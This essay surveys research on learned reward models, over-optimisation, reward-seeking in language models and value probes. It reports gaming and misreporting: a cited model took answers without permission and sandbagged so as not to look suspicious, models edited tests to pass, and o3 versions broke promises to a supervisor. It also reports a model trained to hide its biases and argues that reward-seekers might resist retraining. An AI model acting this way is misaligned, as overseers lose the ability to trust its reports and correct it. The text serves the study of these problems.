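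To rule out differences in the data as the cause, the team trained its own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Making it small took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons. One outside pair of reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

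These tests used single words, so they don't measure how much the bias changes the ranking of long answers. In preference training, the reference model influences the trained model through the KL penalty. Christian and colleagues show that a base model can also influence the reward model's score. Two developers who used the same human judgements and fitted them equally well could therefore give their agents different utility functions.

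### Rewards that train only one agent

In robotics and games, an agent usually learns together with its reward model. People or a program compare clips of the agent's behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains on the updated reward. Even if the agent ends up behaving well, the reward model may not have captured the task.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion by freezing the finished reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so they could measure each agent's performance against it. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged body learns to run. They varied the original agent's total training on this task from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The original agent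 did better on the true reward when it trained for longer, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model did worse.

With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, which may explain this. The reward model had few examples of how bad running differs from mediocre running, and a beginner needs that information. The reward model was not necessarily wrong about the best behaviour, since the new agents may have had too little guidance to reach it.

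In a second experiment, the researchers removed that doubt by computing a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly, so poor guidance along the way could not explain a failure. The agent moved around a small grid with two rooms joined by a doorway, and the true reward came from staying in the inside room. Some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and got almost no true reward. The original agents had rarely gone outside, so the comparisons hardly constrained the scores there, and the network sometimes scored an outside square higher than any square inside. McKinney and colleagues call these errors "reward delusions".

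The original agent had therefore passed a fit test only in the places it visited. Averaging five separately trained reward models removed the failures in this grid, because their errors outside those places partly cancelled. The original agents did about equally well with one model or five, so watching them would not have revealed the difference. McKinney and colleagues argue that a reward that works only for the agent that trained with it should count as a training aid for one policy, not as a learned reward function.

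Later work had more success by starting from a human-written reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2026) learned only a correction to that reward, from comparisons between the behaviour it produced and that of a reference policy. They then repeated McKinney's test in simulations of motorway traffic, insulin treatment and pandemic lockdowns. New agents trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best achievable performance in all three.

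Longer training gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually worsened performance in the insulin task. The researchers advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as the agents were trained for during the repair. That is sensible engineering, but it would be an odd instruction for a utility function, because an agent is supposed to always prefer more expected utility.

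In a simple case from the same study, a reward learned from scratch went wrong. A robot had to water tomatoes in a grid, and the true reward counted only the first visit to each plant. In every comparison, the better run was the one that visited more squares with tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward counted every visit, so the best policy under it was to stay at one plant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues identify this as the confusion of means with ends that Marklund and colleagues had described.

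Earlier work had found that a learned reward model can predict rewards correctly while relying on the wrong features. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) trained networks to predict the true reward from images, then examined them with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. In one grid environment, the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a green goal square. The network had learned to output about 1 when no goal was visible and about 0 otherwise, which works in training because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. Erasing the goal from an image also made the network output about 1.

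Agents trained on this reward did well, even in a new grid with two goals. The network's output in that grid was about 0 at a goal and slightly lower elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. As with shaping rewards, very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. But Michaud and colleagues point out that if the grid contained an object that removed every goal, an agent maximising the reward would go straight to it.

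Michaud and colleagues also found that a reward model for the video game *Seaquest* relied mainly on the score display. In *Breakout*, where the display changes one step too late to help, the network attended to the ball. Hiding the display made the *Seaquest* predictions much noisier, yet a policy trained on the noisy reward did about as well in the real game. A saliency map can therefore show that a reward model depends on an irrelevant feature, but not whether an agent will exploit it.

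### A planner as an adversary

An agent is more likely to exploit its reward model when it plans, because a search through many plans favours those the model overrates, just as it does with a value estimate. The search then works like an adversarial attack on the reward model, although nothing in the planner aims to deceive. Finding a strange situation in which the score is too high is often easier than doing the task well.

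Gao and colleagues give a formula for the mildest version of the problem. Suppose the score is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0. Then the expected true value of a plan with score s is

s × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(noise)].

If both variances are 1, a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The agent will get less than the score predicts on average, but it still gains by choosing plans with higher scores.

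If the noise is larger in unfamiliar situations, a plan with a higher score can have a lower expected true value. Suppose half of the plans are familiar, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and half are unfamiliar, with noise of standard deviation 3. True values have a standard deviation of 1 in both halves. Among plans that score 2, about 41% are familiar, and the expected true value is 0.78. Among plans that score 4, only about 1% are familiar, and the expected true value is 0.43. An agent that searches harder and finds a plan that scores 4 instead of 2 therefore does worse on average.

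### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how far this happens with language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model.

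The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. Since d is a square root, the whole benefit is gone at four times the divergence of the peak. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

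Larger proxies and more data both allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for the two sizes of language model that Gao and colleagues compared, although they had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy faster.

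More recent evidence on size is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that more capable agents often exploit misspecified rewards more, reaching a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. It also reports that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion when both trained directly on comparisons. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation occurs with reinforcement learning, direct preference methods and selection among drafts, and can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. High accuracy on test comparisons doesn't rule it out, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats that accuracy and the performance of a policy trained on the reward model as separate quantities.

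Aouad and colleagues asked how much true reward a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain over the initial policy can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others, so the agent can do no better than find the best relevant answer among those. The best of n normal draws improves only with the square root of ln n.

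This ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant (p = 1) and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%, from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. A divergence budget much larger than ln(pM) cannot increase the true gain further, and it allows over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data M, they picked the number of drafts that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Using ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence of slow growth than of the exact law. The gold model's scores also stood in for human preferences, which may behave differently.

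A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a theorem that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions have this property only if one of them is constant. Aouad and colleagues mention an exception for pairs that put all policies in the same order. A reward model with any real error, however small, therefore ranks some policies in the wrong order, but the theorem doesn't establish whether an agent would find those policies or how much damage they would do.

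### Does a broken score make an agent incoherent?

One hopeful answer is that an agent with a badly wrong reward model would stop acting competently before it became dangerous. If the planner considers situations where the model's score is mostly noise, the highest-scoring plan will fit that noise and make little sense as a plan. The agent could then plan effectively only where its reward model remained accurate. The reward model and the agent's other knowledge may also come from the same kind of network and training, in which case we might expect them to become unreliable at about the same point.

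An agent can coherently maximise the expected value of a wrong function. The theorem's axioms require preferences to be consistent with one another, but don't require them to be sensible. A score could end up measuring only the agent's own sensor readings, and the agent could still pursue high readings consistently and skilfully.

The experiments mostly support the reply. The policy that stays at one tomato plant and the policy that leaves the inside room for an overrated square outside both follow their learned rewards consistently. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall, so the optimisation was still working, but for the wrong quantity. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin but was still skilled at avoiding obstacles when its apparent goal no longer matched the designers'.

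The hopeful view remains somewhat plausible if the errors are fragile, so that a tiny change in the scene moves the highest score from one meaningless plan to another. An agent that replans at every step with such a score may keep switching plans and achieve little. If the overrated situations are stable and within its reach, the agent would instead pursue a bizarre goal steadily. An agent that also tracked its uncertainty about the score could avoid some of these situations, much as averaging five reward models removed the delusions in the two-room grid.

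*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses what happens if a very capable agent stays coherent. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy that maximises a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. This reward may be learned from human comparisons. The paper contrasts a robot controlled by a random network, which falls over and does no great harm, with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function. The superintelligent robot rearranges the world to suit its reward function, and almost any such rearrangement is terrible for people.

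They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two cases. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable agent produces a catastrophic result unless its proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. One condition, which a sceptic may doubt, is that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless compared with the present. Under the same conditions, an agent whose capability is limited to the right degree produces valuable outcomes, which is consistent with the peak that Gao and colleagues measured.

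Each comparison supplies at most one bit of information, so even the 300,000 in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset supply at most 300,000 bits. A reward model also starts with what its base model learned from human writing, which may contribute far more information. But the Llama and Gemma results suggest that what it starts with varies with the base model, and Marklund and colleagues' argument applies to whatever errors remain in the combined score.

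## Can a trained model come to pursue its grader's approval?

A student can write an exam essay to please an examiner they will never meet, as long as they have some idea of what the examiner likes. Similarly, a language model may learn during training which kinds of answer its reward model scores highly. After developers switch the reward model off, the language model may still choose answers because they would score well. Its utility function would then be defined by reference to the reward model's scores, although the language model itself would contain only an estimate of them.

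A model can produce high-scoring answers without seeking its grader's approval. Suppose a reward model favoured code with many comments, and the trained model now writes many comments. It may do so out of habit, without using any information about reward models. It may be able to predict that the reward model would prefer comments, but write them because they help the user. Or it may write them for the score. The model would write the same code in all three cases until it learned that graders now prefer code without comments, while users still want comments. It would then stop only if it had been writing them for the score.

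A model that predicts its grader's reaction can even choose to score below the maximum. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos. The model got the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

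### Reward as a cause and as an aim

According to a well-known argument, a trained agent does not aim at reward. Suppose an engineer trains an apple-picking robot by pressing a button whenever it puts a ripe apple in the basket. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action. Early in training, these concern colours, branches and the robot's gripper. Thoughts about the button have played no part in the robot's choices, so the presses don't strengthen them. If the robot later finds out about the button, it need not want to press it. It might even avoid pressing it, because doing so would train it to press buttons and make it worse at picking ripe apples.

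The policy with the highest reward would press the button if it could. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find that policy, but they assume far more exploration than a robot in an orchard can do. Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a press always follows a ripe apple and never comes otherwise, a robot that aims at ripe apples earns as much reward as one that aims at presses. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

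The second part of the argument is that reward is not a utility function. A utility function measures how good outcomes are, whereas reward is a signal that changes the agent. Potential-based shaping supports this, since it changes the rewards without changing the best policy. GRPO does too, because it rescales the scores in each group, so scores of 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as scores of 1,000 and 0. Apart from any KL penalty, training pushes the model equally hard in both cases. Using the larger scores for a more important task would therefore not teach the model that the task is more important.

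This second point concerns what reward does during training, and doesn't rule out a model coming to treat the score as its aim. If such a model knew the reward for each task, it would strongly prefer to work on the one with a reward of 1,000, even though its GRPO updates hadn't taught it that preference.

The first point is weaker for language models than for the robot. A language model is trained on text about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning before its reward training begins, so some of its early reasoning may already concern what the grader checks. If that reasoning raises its scores, training will strengthen it. On tests designed to reveal such reasoning, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30–32% of transcripts from two partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3.

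### When reward-seeking spreads

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population, makes this disagreement more precise. Let T be 1 for an answer that shows some trait and 0 for one that doesn't. If training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight w that depends on its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the share of answers with the trait changes by

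Cov(w, T) / E[w].

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts pass 80% of the time and the others 50%, and the weights equal these pass rates. The average weight is 0.53 and the covariance is 0.08 − 0.053 = 0.027. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives a rise of about 5 points, so the share grows to 15%. The grader doesn't need to see the reasoning for this to happen. But if the model never reasons about its grader, the covariance is 0 and the share stays at 0.

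*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a very small model, a table of probabilities trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, while the experiments varied how common a trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality. The equation matched the trait's spread very closely, and a trait that no action displayed could not spread. The argument about the robot assumes that reward-related thoughts are initially absent or almost absent, which is much less likely in a model trained on a large part of the internet.

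A model that rarely reasons about reward at first may still learn to seek it if training is varied enough. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training can make up for a lower initial probability of reasoning about reward, because thinking about the grader can help in every kind of task, while a narrow habit helps in only one.

Suppose a narrow habit starts out a thousand times as likely as reasoning about the grader, and each update multiplies the weight of whatever it strengthens by 1.01. If 1,000 updates are all on one kind of task, both grow equally and the habit keeps its lead. If the updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own habit, every habit gets only 100 of them, while reasoning about the grader gets all 1,000. Reasoning about the grader then gains on each habit by a factor of 1.01⁹⁰⁰, or about 7,750, and ends up nearly eight times as likely.

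Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Van der Weij and the other researchers argue that such measurements provide a shared basis for testing arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

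Doing what the user wants can also help in every kind of task, so training on varied tasks doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking. The two get different rewards only when the grader makes mistakes, for example when a program passes its tests because the model has edited the test file. Chance may also matter. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* argues that the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first, and that the reward doesn't fully determine the reasoning behind the behaviour. Two models could therefore get the same scores from the same grader but have different aims.

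### Chocolate in every recipe

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic deliberately built a model whose aim referred to a scorer, for an auditing game in which other researchers tried to discover its hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026), which tested another auditing technique on the model, reports that the model learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer. One was that they give recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and another was that they penalise a certain kind of data type in the programming language Kotlin. Further training taught the model to hide these biases.

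The models learned the claims from training on documents about reward models, and Højmark and colleagues report that models taught this way generalised to behave as the claims implied. This matters because a set of habits and a goal defined by a scorer lead to different predictions about new cases. A model with only habits needs practice at each habit, such as putting chocolate in recipes, before it will show it, whereas a model that aims at high scores needs only to learn that chocolate scores well. If the score-seeking model then reads about a fifty-third bias, its behaviour should change again, although its aim has stayed the same.

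Because the claims were false, an engineer who checked the original reward model's scores would find no reason for the trained model to add chocolate to its recipes. To predict that behaviour, the engineer would have to know what the trained model believes about reward models.

*Diff Mining* also found traces of the aim by comparing the model's word probabilities with those of a version without this training. The words whose probability rose most included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", which each relate to a single bias, and "AI", which reflects what all 52 biases have in common. Such a list identifies the topics of the training but can't establish whether the model acts to get a high score. Because the developers intended this result, the model shows that such an aim is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

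### Setting the grader against the user

Højmark and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, looked for the pursuit of a grader's approval in models that nobody had designed to pursue it. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a program that checks answers, or a monitor that watches the deployed model.

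The easiest test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's shorter account of the work, gives an example in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But models may disbelieve such text or recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, took one conflict between users' preferences and a grader's for a test, and submitted code in the style users preferred.

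The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on generated documents, about 4,600 for each belief. These documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, treated the belief as true. They described what the grader or the users liked but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

A single belief wasn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style and starts to use it, it may have inferred that users like it too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a European law required one style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. So the researchers set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers style f and the users prefer the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse.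 The measure is the difference

logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(users prefer f),

where R is the share of answers in style f and logit turns a share into log-odds.

Suppose the log-odds of using style f are the sum of a habit h, a pull g towards whatever the grader prefers and a pull u towards whatever the users prefer. They are h + g − u in the copy where the grader prefers f and the users don't, and h − g + u in the copy where these preferences are swapped. The habit cancels out, so the difference is 2(g − u). This is zero whenever the two pulls are equal, even if both are strong. It can also be large even if parties outside the comparison have a stronger pull on the model than either the grader or the users.

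The styles were harmless choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. Besides the grader and the users, the parties were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The team first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way before this training.

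### What the versions of o3 did

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the grader's influence relative to every other party grew over the run. The differences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents, which should have affected all the pairs. The growth was clear on short programming tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main kinds of task.

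Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
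|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference in log-odds grew from about 0.7 for the early version to 4.2 for the late version. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so even without them it behaved much as if finishing was what counted. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, also showed a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late version.

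Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by changing the tests. For one style, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Yudelson and Ivanov also report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that these two models sought reward more often after training on tasks that allowed cheating. The cheating carried over to tasks structured differently from the training tasks.

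The growth in o3 was observed in one training run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. Training on documents may also change more than the intended belief. The team found no sign that this explained the results, but did not compare the models before and after this training on a wide range of unrelated prompts. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a failure to find anything in a new model could be due to a poor set of documents. Models sometimes failed to recall an implanted belief during a task even when they could state it when asked. A more capable model might also notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences.

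### Approval as an end or as a means

These experiments come close to a use test. Reversing the late o3's beliefs about its grader changed whether it kept a promise, whereas reversing a discarded reward model's scores has no effect. The model uses its own estimate of the grader's scores. Højmark and colleagues summarise more direct evidence from Anthropic. Researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and steering the model's activations against it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

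A model can pursue its grader's approval to a greater or lesser degree. The late o3 broke its promise in 9% of cases even when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, which an agent that cared only about the grader's approval would presumably never have done. In the simple model above, the result means only that o3's utility gave more weight to the grader than to the leadership.

Whether approval passes the type test depends on why the model wants it. If the model wants approval for its own sake, the grader's verdict would be the outcome in Savage's terms, and the model's ideas about what the grader likes would be its beliefs. The experiment changed only those beliefs, and the model's choices changed as they would in an agent that values the verdict. A weather forecast similarly changes the expected utility of leaving an umbrella at home. But a model may also seek approval to protect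 some other goal, for example to prevent developers from retraining it. Approval is then a means, and the utility function is something else. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both possibilities, and their measurements can't distinguish them.

In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning recalls that many people thought the late version pursued only reward in the current episode, and found it less worrying for that reason. The researcher concludes that "we can't tell what it is". Asking the model doesn't help much, because almost any question about reward leads it to reason at length about what the questioner wants to hear. The difference matters in practice because, according to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the strongest reason to expect reward-seekers to resist further training applies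 to models that please their overseers now to achieve something else later.

Models that want reward for its own sake could still differ in which quantity they want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that pursues the reward of the current episode from one that pursues the return on a single action, and says there is no particular reason to expect either aim over the other. Suppose a model can have a reward of 1 now or 1.05 ten steps later. Waiting gives a higher total for the episode, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the later reward is worth only about 0.95, so taking the reward now gives a higher return. In the many training tasks that give a single reward at the end, the two aims may never lead to different choices.

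The evidence on transfer is incomplete. The late o3's sensitivity to its grader appeared in the honesty tests and in harmless matters of style, but in every case the model had learned that a grader existed and what it approved of. When nobody is grading, the grader's approval may be undefined. The model might then act for a grader it imagines, treat the user as the new grader, or fall back on its habits. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seekers to be least reliable in these situations, because nothing ties their behaviour to what the developers intended.

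## Do language models hold value estimates of their own, and do they act on them?

A language model may estimate value even if its developers discarded the critic or never trained one. As the model writes a solution, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token, and some of them may track how likely the solution is to succeed. Nobody labels the activations, so researchers look for a value estimate with a probe, a small model they fit to the activations.

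### What a value probe can show

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden state. To train a value probe, a researcher has the model answer many questions, grades the answers and saves the hidden states. The probe learns to predict from a hidden state whether the answer will be right. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small two-layer network as a value probe, using bootstrapped targets like those of many critics.

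They tested the probe on hidden states from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Given one question the model went on to solve and one it went on to fail, the probe scored the solved question higher 67% of the time on average across four models and two sets of questions, where guessing would give 50%. With hidden states from the end of a finished answer, the figure was mostly above 80%.

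As with the probes of AlphaZero, this accuracy may come from something that is only correlated with success, such as the length of the question. Long problems tend to be hard, and ranking questions by length alone was right 62% of the time on average. For the smallest of the four models, ranking by length was more accurate than the probe.

A probe can't establish that the model uses the information the probe detects, whereas in a chess engine we know that the search uses the value head. A probe's accuracy measures how well the estimate predicts results, so it doesn't settle the fit test, which is whether the model chooses what the estimate ranks highest.

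### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues next tested how much of the hidden state the probe needs. They removed the inputs it weighted least, and its accuracy hardly changed even when less than 1% of them were left. They call these remaining inputs value neurons, although each is just one number in the hidden state. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 1% is about 36 of 3,584 numbers.

To test whether the model needs these neurons, the researchers set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time while it solved competition mathematics problems. The model's normal accuracy was 75.2%. With the value neurons zeroed, accuracy ranged from 37.0% in layer 2 to 1.2% in layer 5 and averaged 20.3% over four layers. When the same number of random neurons were zeroed, accuracy averaged 74.6%. Zeroing neurons chosen by a similar probe for predicting the next token made no difference either.

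The damage was also selective. The table shows what happened when they zeroed the value neurons in layer 2.

| Test | Normal accuracy | Value neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall (EntityQuestions) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

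Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on a different sample of answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons also overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and zeroing large activations may harm the model regardless of what they represent. However, zeroing several known kinds of outlier neurons did much less damage, and accuracy on competition mathematics never fell below 65.8%.

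The difference between reasoning and recall could also come from the length of the answers. A mathematical solution takes hundreds of tokens, while a fact takes only a few. If the intervention gave each step a 0.5% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a 200-step solution would avoid such an error only 37% of the time, compared with 99.5% for a one-step answer. General damage to the model's processing could therefore look like damage specific to reasoning.

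Zeroing these neurons is also a crude version of the use test. If a model chooses by its value estimate, raising the estimate for one option should make the model more likely to choose it. The experiment shows that the model reasons badly without these neurons, but not that it prefers options with high value estimates.

Even if the neurons do represent value and the model uses them, the quantity they represent would still be the model's chance of reaching a correct answer, which is closer to confidence than to wanting. Giving the model a calculator would raise that chance without changing the model's aims. A model that aimed to fail an exam could use the same estimate to pick the line of reasoning with the lowest chance of success. The estimate therefore fails the type test, like any other forecast.

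Reward training also doesn't seem to have created these neurons. Xu and colleagues compared the original model with two versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. In each version, about 45% of the top 1% of neurons were also in the original model's top 1%, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

The same researchers trained another probe to estimate how much each paragraph of a solution changes the chance of success. They called the neurons it relies on "dopamine neurons". At each paragraph, they had a model draft four candidates and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random picks. The probe's estimate affects the answer here only because an outside program uses it to choose among drafts, as it could use a reward model's score.

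### Right readout, wrong move

A harder test of fit is to compare a model's choice with the value estimate in its activations at the same moment. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, acting as agents in two simple environments.

One task was a 5 by 5 grid in which the agent had to reach a goal within 24 moves. It could see only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed every obstacle it had found so far. The other was WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent searched and clicked for up to 15 steps and received a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matched the request. The agents did poorly and often alternated between the same two actions. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 12.6% of grids and got into such a loop in 81.2%.

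The researchers defined "value" separately for each environment. In the grid, they scored a move by the length of the shortest remaining path, treating unseen cells as open. On the shopping site, they had the model continue 40 times from each candidate product and averaged the rewards. They then trained linear probes to rank the available moves or products from hidden states recorded before the model chose.

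The probes ranked the options well, even where a detour around an obstacle made the straight-line choice wrong. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so the model itself had probably done most of the path-finding. Yet the model often chose an option other than the one the probes ranked highest. The table gives shares of all the decisions that Luo and colleagues examined.

| Environment and model | Readout right, choice wrong | Choice right, readout wrong |
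|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Shopping, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In the grid, the readout from Qwen2.5-7B was right in about 98% of states, while the model's own move was right in about 41%. On the shopping site, the models chose the better product only 49–55% of the time. Luo and colleagues call this gap between the readout and the model's choices value-policy dissociation. The CoinRun agent also ran past the wall to which its critic assigned the highest value, but that critic was trained to estimate value, and the language models were not.

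Luo and colleagues interpret the gap as the model failing to use information it has. But they chose the target value, so the gap could also mean that the model has a different aim.

In the grid, poor use seems more likely. The model was prompted to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and moving back and forth between two cells would serve hardly any aim the model might have. A habit of repeating earlier text would better explain this movement.

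The shopping results are less clear. Qwen2.5-32B bought something in only 51.5% of its episodes, and doubling the number of steps raised this to 52.8%, so it wasn't simply running out of time. An observer who supposed that it preferred browsing would have to show that this preference also predicts its choices on other sites.

The value of a product in this experiment also depends on what the model does after clicking on it. Suppose a lamp matches the request perfectly, but its page has many options and the model usually makes mistakes there. If the model averages a reward of 0.3 after clicking on that lamp and 0.5 after clicking on a plainer one, the plainer lamp counts as the better choice. Picking the perfect match would then count as an error, even though the model's only mistake was to overestimate how well it would handle the page.

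### Why reading and steering need different directions

Luo and colleagues also tried to change the models' choices by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden state as the model runs. They first steered along the direction that the probe reads. An edit just large enough to raise the probe's estimate for one action had little effect on the model's choice. Larger edits worked at some layers, but not consistently.

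They instead learned how hidden states change when values change. For the grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was blocked in one and free in the other. They recorded how the probe's values and the hidden states differed within each pair, and fitted a map from value differences to hidden-state differences. For the shopping site, they did the same with better and worse products. Edits made with this map moved the models' choices more reliably, especially in later layers. Random edits of the same size and edits from a scrambled version of the map did not consistently have this effect.

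The models may still use the value that the probe reads, because the best direction for reading a value can differ from the direction that changes it. To find the weight of flour in a bowl, we subtract the bowl's weight from the total, but adding flour changes only the total. Steering along the readout direction would be like adding flour while making the bowl lighter, which puts the system into an unnatural state.

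The mathematics of linear probes is similar. Let Δμ be the difference between the average hidden state with a concept present and the average with it absent, and let Σ be the covariance of hidden states within each group. The groups' averages differ along Δμ, but the direction that best separates the groups is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, which gives less weight to noisy dimensions and uses some dimensions only to cancel noise in others.

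Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. To keep the comparison fair, they limited how much each edit could disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text. Steering favoured directions closer to Δμ than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. They didn't study value, but Luo and colleagues' map for the shopping site is essentially a weighted average of differences between better and worse products, so it should resemble Δμ more than the probe does. We should therefore expect steering along a probe's direction to have a weak effect even in a model that uses the value. The many cases where the model chose wrongly although the readout was right are better evidence of dissociation.

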